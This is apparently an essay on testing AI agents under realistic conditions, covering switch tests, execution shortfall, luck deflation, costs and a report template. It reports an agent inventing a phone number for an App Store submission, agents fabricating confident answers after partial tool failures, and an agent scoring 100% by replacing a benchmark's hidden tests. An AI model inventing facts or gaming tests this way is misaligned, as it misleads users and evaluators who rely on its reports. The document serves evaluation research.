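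The third claim fails on this evidence, because the run needed people to keep it going. The agent also gave Apple an invented phone number instead of asking for a real one. Kapoor and colleagues had told it that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number. Apple approved the app, and the researchers found the false number only when they later read the agent's logs. To show that the agent invents information in fewer than 1% of submissions, they would need about 300 runs without a single case, and someone would have to check every run's logs.

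## A protocol for testing agents under realistic execution

The App Store run supported one claim about the agent and counted against another, so testers have to know which claim they are testing before they choose a test's assumptions. The protocol below is a proposal for doing this. Most of its steps exist separately in finance or agent testing, but the combination is new, as is a measure of execution shortfall for agents that do not trade. Nobody has yet tried the whole protocol on a real agent.

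1. State the claim, including who will use the agent and under what conditions.
2. Write down the execution convention.
3. List what the agent may know at decision time, and check that nothing else reaches it.
4. Run paired switch tests for information, the clock, limits and the cost of actions.
5. Run the test with all the realistic settings at once.
6. Record every configuration in a trial ledger.
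7. Test the chosen configuration on fresh tasks, or deflate its score.
8. Report the ceiling score and the operating score, with intervals.

### Claim, convention and information

A claim about test results has to specify what the test compares. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, give the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same harness, the difference is evidence about the models. If each had a harness optimized for it, the scores compare two complete agents. A company choosing between finished products should let each keep its own rules for retrying failed actions, but a researcher comparing models should give both the same rules.

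The execution convention should state whether the environment changes while the agent thinks, what happens when an action fails, whether the harness retries it, and when the run ends. Published tests often report at least the limits on a run, which vary widely. In *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026), one benchmark gives an agent 24,000 seconds per task and no turn limit, while another gives it 3,600 seconds and 50 turns. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends publishing the environment's exact version and logs complete enough to replay a run.

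In the third step, the tester lists the records available at decision time and removes all later ones. The tester can audit this with the methods described earlier: altering later records to see whether the agent's actions change, searching repositories for later commits, and asking the model what it remembers about the tasks.

### Four switches

Each paired switch test compares an idealized setting with the one in the claim.

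| Assumption | Idealized setting | Realistic setting |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Later records are within reach | Only records from before decision time |
| Clock | The environment waits for the agent | The environment keeps changing |
| Limits | Unlimited time, memory and attempts | The user's deadline and budget |
| Action costs | Every action works and is free | Actions fail as often as in real use, and each has a price |

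Testers do not have to build all of this themselves. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) can reject tool calls with a probability of 0%, 10% or 30%, and *Bench2Robust* (2026) adds tool failures to existing benchmarks.

The separate tests show which assumptions matter, but they cannot replace a run that combines all the realistic settings. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) ran more than 15,000 tests with one kind of disruption each, and others that mixed several kinds. An agent's performance under the more harmful disruption alone did not predict its performance under mixed disruptions.

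### An execution shortfall for agents that do not trade

Perold's implementation shortfall compares a paper portfolio with a real one. For an agent that does not trade, the equivalent is

execution shortfall = S(ideal) − S(measured).

S(ideal) is the score when every action takes effect immediately, in full and as intended. S(measured) is the score with the delays, tool failures and partial completions that the agent would face in real use. Both runs need the same tasks, model, harness and information, and neither should include leaked records.

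The shortfall can be negative, since friction sometimes helps, as it did for the trading policy whose return rose from 5.0% to 7.6%. It can also be very large. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites a test called AgentChaos, which lowered pass@1 by up to 50 points by disrupting the connection between the harness and the model. That figure is the largest drop under deliberately introduced faults, so it does not estimate the shortfall in ordinary use.

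Testers should take particular care to simulate partial completion. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents with realistic faults, such as a locked database or a query result cut short. The agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of cases, and 6% to 26% of the runs with faults ended in a confident but invented answer. Agents tended to admit failure when a tool refused access outright, but when it returned only part of the data, up to 38% of runs ended in an invented answer. A simulator that produces only clear error messages would miss many of these invented answers.

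The tester should count honest failures and invented answers separately. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) suggests distinguishing between tasks the agent attempted, those it technically completed, those it completed within the rules, and those an outside check confirmed as complete.

### Estimating friction from usage logs

A company that already uses an agent can estimate these frictions from its logs. For each action, the log should contain the tool, the start and end times, the response, and whether the intended change happened. Confirming the change often requires a separate check, because a request can succeed even if the reply never arrives.

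The simulator should reproduce only failures that the environment causes. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that command-line calls failed 28.4% of the time for one version of the model Gemma and 16.6% for one version of the model Qwen. Another version of Gemma failed in 95.4% of its 2,757 attempts to edit a file. A rate that high probably reflects the model's own mistakes, such as badly formatted edits. The model will make those mistakes again in the test, so a simulator that also added them would count them twice.

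The timing of failures matters as well as their rate. If each action independently fails 2% of the time, a task with 30 actions has a 45% chance of at least one failure. If the failures instead come from a few long outages, most tasks have none and a few become impossible. The simulator should therefore replay whole stretches of the log instead of drawing single failures at random. This also preserves the occasional very long delay, which would be lost if the simulator used an average.

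Logs can make conditions look easier than they are, because people stop giving an agent tasks where its tools keep failing. A team without logs can test several failure rates and report how the score changes.

### When to replay and when to rerun

Fixed-response replay is sufficient when a friction changes only what a run costs. For example, a charge per request does not affect what the agent sees next, so the tester can add it to recorded runs. If a friction changes the agent's later observations or options, the tester has to run the agent again. For trading agents, Xu, Wang and colleagues recommend first deducting costs from a fixed record of trades, then rerunning the agent under conditions that change its cash, its fills or the arrival of information.

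Testers may not need to rerun an agent to estimate how it would perform under a time limit. If the harness saved the state of the environment throughout a run with no time limit, they can grade what the agent had finished after 30 minutes. This only approximates a run with a limit, because an agent that knows its deadline might work differently.

Timeouts usually require a rerun. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that when agents simply retry after an unclear failure, they often repeat actions that had already succeeded. A real agent could charge a customer twice this way, but replaying a run that had no timeouts would not show it.

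*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) shows the agent a timeout, records whether it retries, and works out the result of that decision in every situation consistent with what the agent saw. Retrying may duplicate the original request if it went through, and giving up leaves the task unfinished if it did not. The tester can evaluate both cases from one recorded decision, without calling the model again.

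### An example with 500 tasks

Suppose a developer claims that an agent can fix bugs in a company's software within 30 minutes, with a programmer reviewing each fix. The agent attempts each of the test's 500 tasks once. In the original setup, the repositories still contain later commits and the agent has unlimited time.

| Later history | Unlimited time | 30-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 70% | 62% |
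| Removed | 65% | 60% |

Removing the history lowers the score by 5 points and imposing the time limit lowers it by 8, but doing both lowers it by 10 instead of 13. In the simplest case, the agent could solve 15 tasks only with both the leaked fix and extra time, perhaps because finding the fix took a long time. Either change alone makes the agent fail these tasks, so adding the two effects counts them twice. Another 10 tasks needed only the leak, and 25 needed only the extra time.

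The tester can divide the 10 points between the two causes by averaging each one's effect over both orders of making the changes. Removing the history causes a drop of 5 points without the time limit and 2 with it, or 3.5 on average. The time limit causes a drop of 8 points with the history and 5 without it, or 6.5 on average.

The ceiling score is 65% because it must exclude leaked fixes. If the time limit is the only friction, the execution shortfall is 65 − 60 = 5 points. The 8-point drop in the first row is a poor measure of this shortfall because that row includes solutions that depended on the leak.

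Both runs used the same tasks, so only the tasks whose result changed contribute to the uncertainty in the shortfall. If b tasks changed from pass to fail and c from fail to pass, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n,

where n is the number of tasks. Agents vary between runs, so suppose that b is 35 and c is 10. The standard error is then 1.3 points, and the 95% interval for the shortfall runs from 2.4 to 7.6 points. Two runs on different sets of 500 tasks would have given an interval from −1.0 to 11.0, which includes zero.

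The 60% score itself is less certain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates a margin of error of about 4.3 points for a pass rate of 40% on 500 tasks, and the margin is the same at 60%.

### Allowing for luck

Suppose the developer compared ten configurations under the corrected conditions and chose this one because its score of 60% was the highest. The standard error of one score is 2.19 points and K(10) is 1.57, so the expected gain from luck is about 3.4 points if the errors are independent. Subtracting it leaves about 56.6%.

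The configurations attempted the same tasks, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, which makes this allowance too large. If the correlation is 0.8, the allowance falls to 1.5 points and the deflated score is 58.5%.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect of luck on a real leaderboard of the same size, with 173 entries on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and two tied for first place at 79.2%. The formula for independent and equally good entries gives an allowance of 4.9 points, but they estimated only 0.90. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, keeping every entry's result on each task together, and found the winner of each draw. They drew fewer than 500 tasks because ordinary resampling is unreliable when the leaders are nearly tied, and then scaled the result to 500. This method accounts for the fact that all entries were tested on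 the same tasks and that many were too weak to win by luck.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.90 points, so even a difference of that size can matter. The tasks could not clearly separate the best 13 entries. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) likewise concludes that close ranks often do not establish which of two agents is better.

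The resampling method still gives only an estimate. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues chose winners on half the tasks of 14 benchmarks and checked them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73.

### Applying a cost schedule

The last part of the example uses the net-value formula. The prices below are invented, and the calculation uses the lower deflated score.

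| Item | Average per task | Price | Value per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working fix | 0.566 | $20 | +$11.32 |
| Model calls and tools | 1 attempt | $1.60 | −$1.60 |
| Programmer's time | 2 minutes | $0.70 per minute | −$1.40 |
| Harmful change | 0.01 | $200 | −$2.00 |
| Net value | | | $6.32 |

The original 70% score with no costs would give a value of $14.00 per task. The smaller luck allowance raises the net value only from $6.32 to $6.70, so the correlation matters much less here than the costs.

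The cost of harm is the least certain item. If the agent made 5 harmful changes in 500 runs, the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 2.3%, or roughly $0.65 to $4.60 per task. Users can replace the $200 assumed for each harmful change with their own figure. At the observed rate, the agent is worth using as long as a harmful change costs less than $832 on average.

### A one-page report

The following table is a template for reporting the results, filled in for the invented example.

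| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fixes bugs within 30 minutes for a programmer who reviews each fix |
| What the test compares | Complete agents, with the versions and settings of model and harness |
| Tasks and date | 500 tasks, one attempt each; version of the task set and date of the test |
| Execution convention | 30-minute limit; code does not change while the agent thinks; harness does not retry failed actions |
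| Information allowed | Code and history from before each fix; no web access |
| Information audit | Later commits removed; result of asking the model about the fixes |
| Ceiling score | 65% (95% interval 61% to 69%) |
| Operating score | 60% (56% to 64%), before correction for luck |
| Execution shortfall | 5 points (2.4 to 7.6), from the time limit alone |
| Effect of each switch | History −5 points, time limit −8, both −10 |
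| Trials | 10 configurations, all on the same tasks |
| Deflated score | 58.5% with a correlation of 0.8; 56.6% if independent |
| Costs per task | $1.60 for computing and 2 minutes of a programmer's time |
| Harm | 5 harmful changes in 500 runs (0.3% to 2.3%) |
| Score for doing nothing | 0% |
| Not tested | Tool failures and partial completions |

The last row is important because a missing friction is easily mistaken for one that had no effect.

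### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from problems they found in existing tests. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* has 43 items, with 20 on grading, 10 on task design and 13 on reporting.

Of ten popular benchmarks assessed with the checklist, seven had flaws in how they judged success, seven had flaws in their tasks, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. These flaws can make scores too high or too low. In SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, an agent could replace the hidden tests with a trivial one and score 100% without solving anything. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser broke because websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points.

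The checklist is much more thorough than the protocol on graders and answer keys. Testers should apply the checklist first, because a realistic clock does not help if the grader accepts wrong answers. But none of the checklist's 43 items covers time limits, delays, the price of actions or the number of configurations that a developer tried.

Planned failures that follow the same rules for every agent are compatible with the purpose of two items that could seem to rule out realistic friction. One requires external tools to remain accessible throughout the test, and the other requires a setup that does not change over time. Both are meant to prevent accidental failures that affect only some agents.

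### Reporting rules for trading agents

The rules proposed for trading agents cover execution better. Xia and colleagues list seven, including stating when orders fill and at what cost, keeping data in chronological order, and publishing code and decision logs. They also say which kinds of study need each rule. Trading costs are essential for a complete trading system, for example, but not for a study that only measures the tone of news. Agent testers can make a similar distinction, since a test of whether a model understands a programming language does not need a live clock.

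Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, propose five minimum standards: controls for memorized outcomes, a list of stocks as it stood on each date, results for several separate periods, returns after costs, and tests in different market conditions. None of the systems they scored met more than two. They cite a re-evaluation of the trading agent FinMem that changed the test period slightly and included costs, which turned a 23% return on Microsoft shares into a 22% loss.

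The table compares the protocol with three of these proposals.

| Step | Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Xia and colleagues | Xu, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Partly | No | Yes |
| Execution convention | Tool versions only | Yes | Yes |
| Information at decision time | Isolation from the answers | Yes | Yes |
| Paired switch tests | No | No | Partly |
| Trial ledger | No | No | Yes |
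| Fresh test or deflation | Partly | Fresh test | Either |
| Costs of actions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intervals or other measures of uncertainty | Yes | No | Yes |

Xu, Wang and colleagues also explain how to count trials for the ledger. Four prompts and three memory settings make 12 configurations, and running each five times gives 60 runs. A researcher who chooses the configuration with the best average selects from 12 options, but one who may publish the best single run selects from up to 60.

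### Objections

Realistic testing takes a lot of computing time and money. The example needs four runs of each task, or 2,000 runs in total. *Mid-Harness* (2026) reports median times of 7.2 and 10.5 minutes per task on two command-line benchmarks. At ten minutes each, 2,000 runs would take 333 hours of computing time, or about seven hours on 50 machines. At $1.60 each, they would cost $3,200.

A tester can save money by first testing each switch on 100 tasks. If results change as often as in the example, the measured effect will have a margin of error of about 6 points, which is small enough to detect a 20-point drop but not a 5-point one. The tester can then run the full set only for switches that have a large effect or are especially important to the claim.

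The friction settings are often arbitrary, and critics can object to this too, but a failure rate of zero is also a setting, and usually a less realistic one. Logs provide the best evidence for choosing nonzero values. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) instead takes its types of failure from problems that developers reported in real software, which shows that the failures occur but not how often. If the right setting remains uncertain, the tester should report results at several levels and show where the ranking changes.

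The choice of failures can also favor certain agents. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) makes its failures disruptive but recoverable, so that every task can still be solved. This rewards agents that keep trying, although in real use the right decision is sometimes to stop and tell the user. *Bench2Robust* includes situations with no workable path as well as ones in which the agent should retry or switch tools.

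A third concern is that new conditions make scores incomparable with older ones. Zhu, Sun and colleagues recommend testing several agents under both sets of conditions. If the scores shift by similar amounts and the ranking stays stable, the old and new results can form a linked series. Otherwise, the tester should treat them as separate benchmarks. Buchanan and colleagues made such a comparison after repairing Terminal-Bench. The rank correlation across 19 agents was 0.958, but individual scores changed by up to 12 points and some agents moved by up to three places. Publishing the result under the old conditions alongside the new operating score would also help.

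Developers may tune their agents to the simulator. If a tool always fails twice and then works, an agent can learn to try three times without learning anything about real failures. The tester can vary the failures, keep their schedule private and reserve some types of failure for the final test. An agent that handles familiar failures much better than the reserved ones may be tuned to the simulator.

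Small details of a simulation can change an agent's behavior even without deliberate tuning. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key that allowed it to repeat a request without duplicating the action, along with a second, unnecessary key. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the second key was described as "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as "Candidate recovery key". Two larger models chose correctly every time. A tester should therefore try several wordings and, where possible, compare the simulated results with logs from real use.

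### Where a small team should start

A small team should begin with the claim, the execution convention and the trial ledger, which take very little work. The ledger is urgent because nobody can reliably reconstruct discarded configurations months later. The team should also set aside some tasks for the final test before trying its first configuration.

Next, the team should remove leaked answers and run an agent that does nothing. Either check can reveal that a score is meaningless, and neither requires a simulator. The team should then read some of the failed runs. If many ran out of time, the first paired switch test should change the time limit. If many ended after a tool error, it should change the tool failure rate.

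Developers can wait to simulate delays and partial completions until the agent has real users, whose logs will show which execution problems are common. Until then, they can publish the agent's score under ideal execution as an upper bound, as long as they list the problems they have not tested. If the agent can make payments or delete records, however, they should test timeouts and partial failures before anyone uses it, because even the first failure could cause a duplicate payment.
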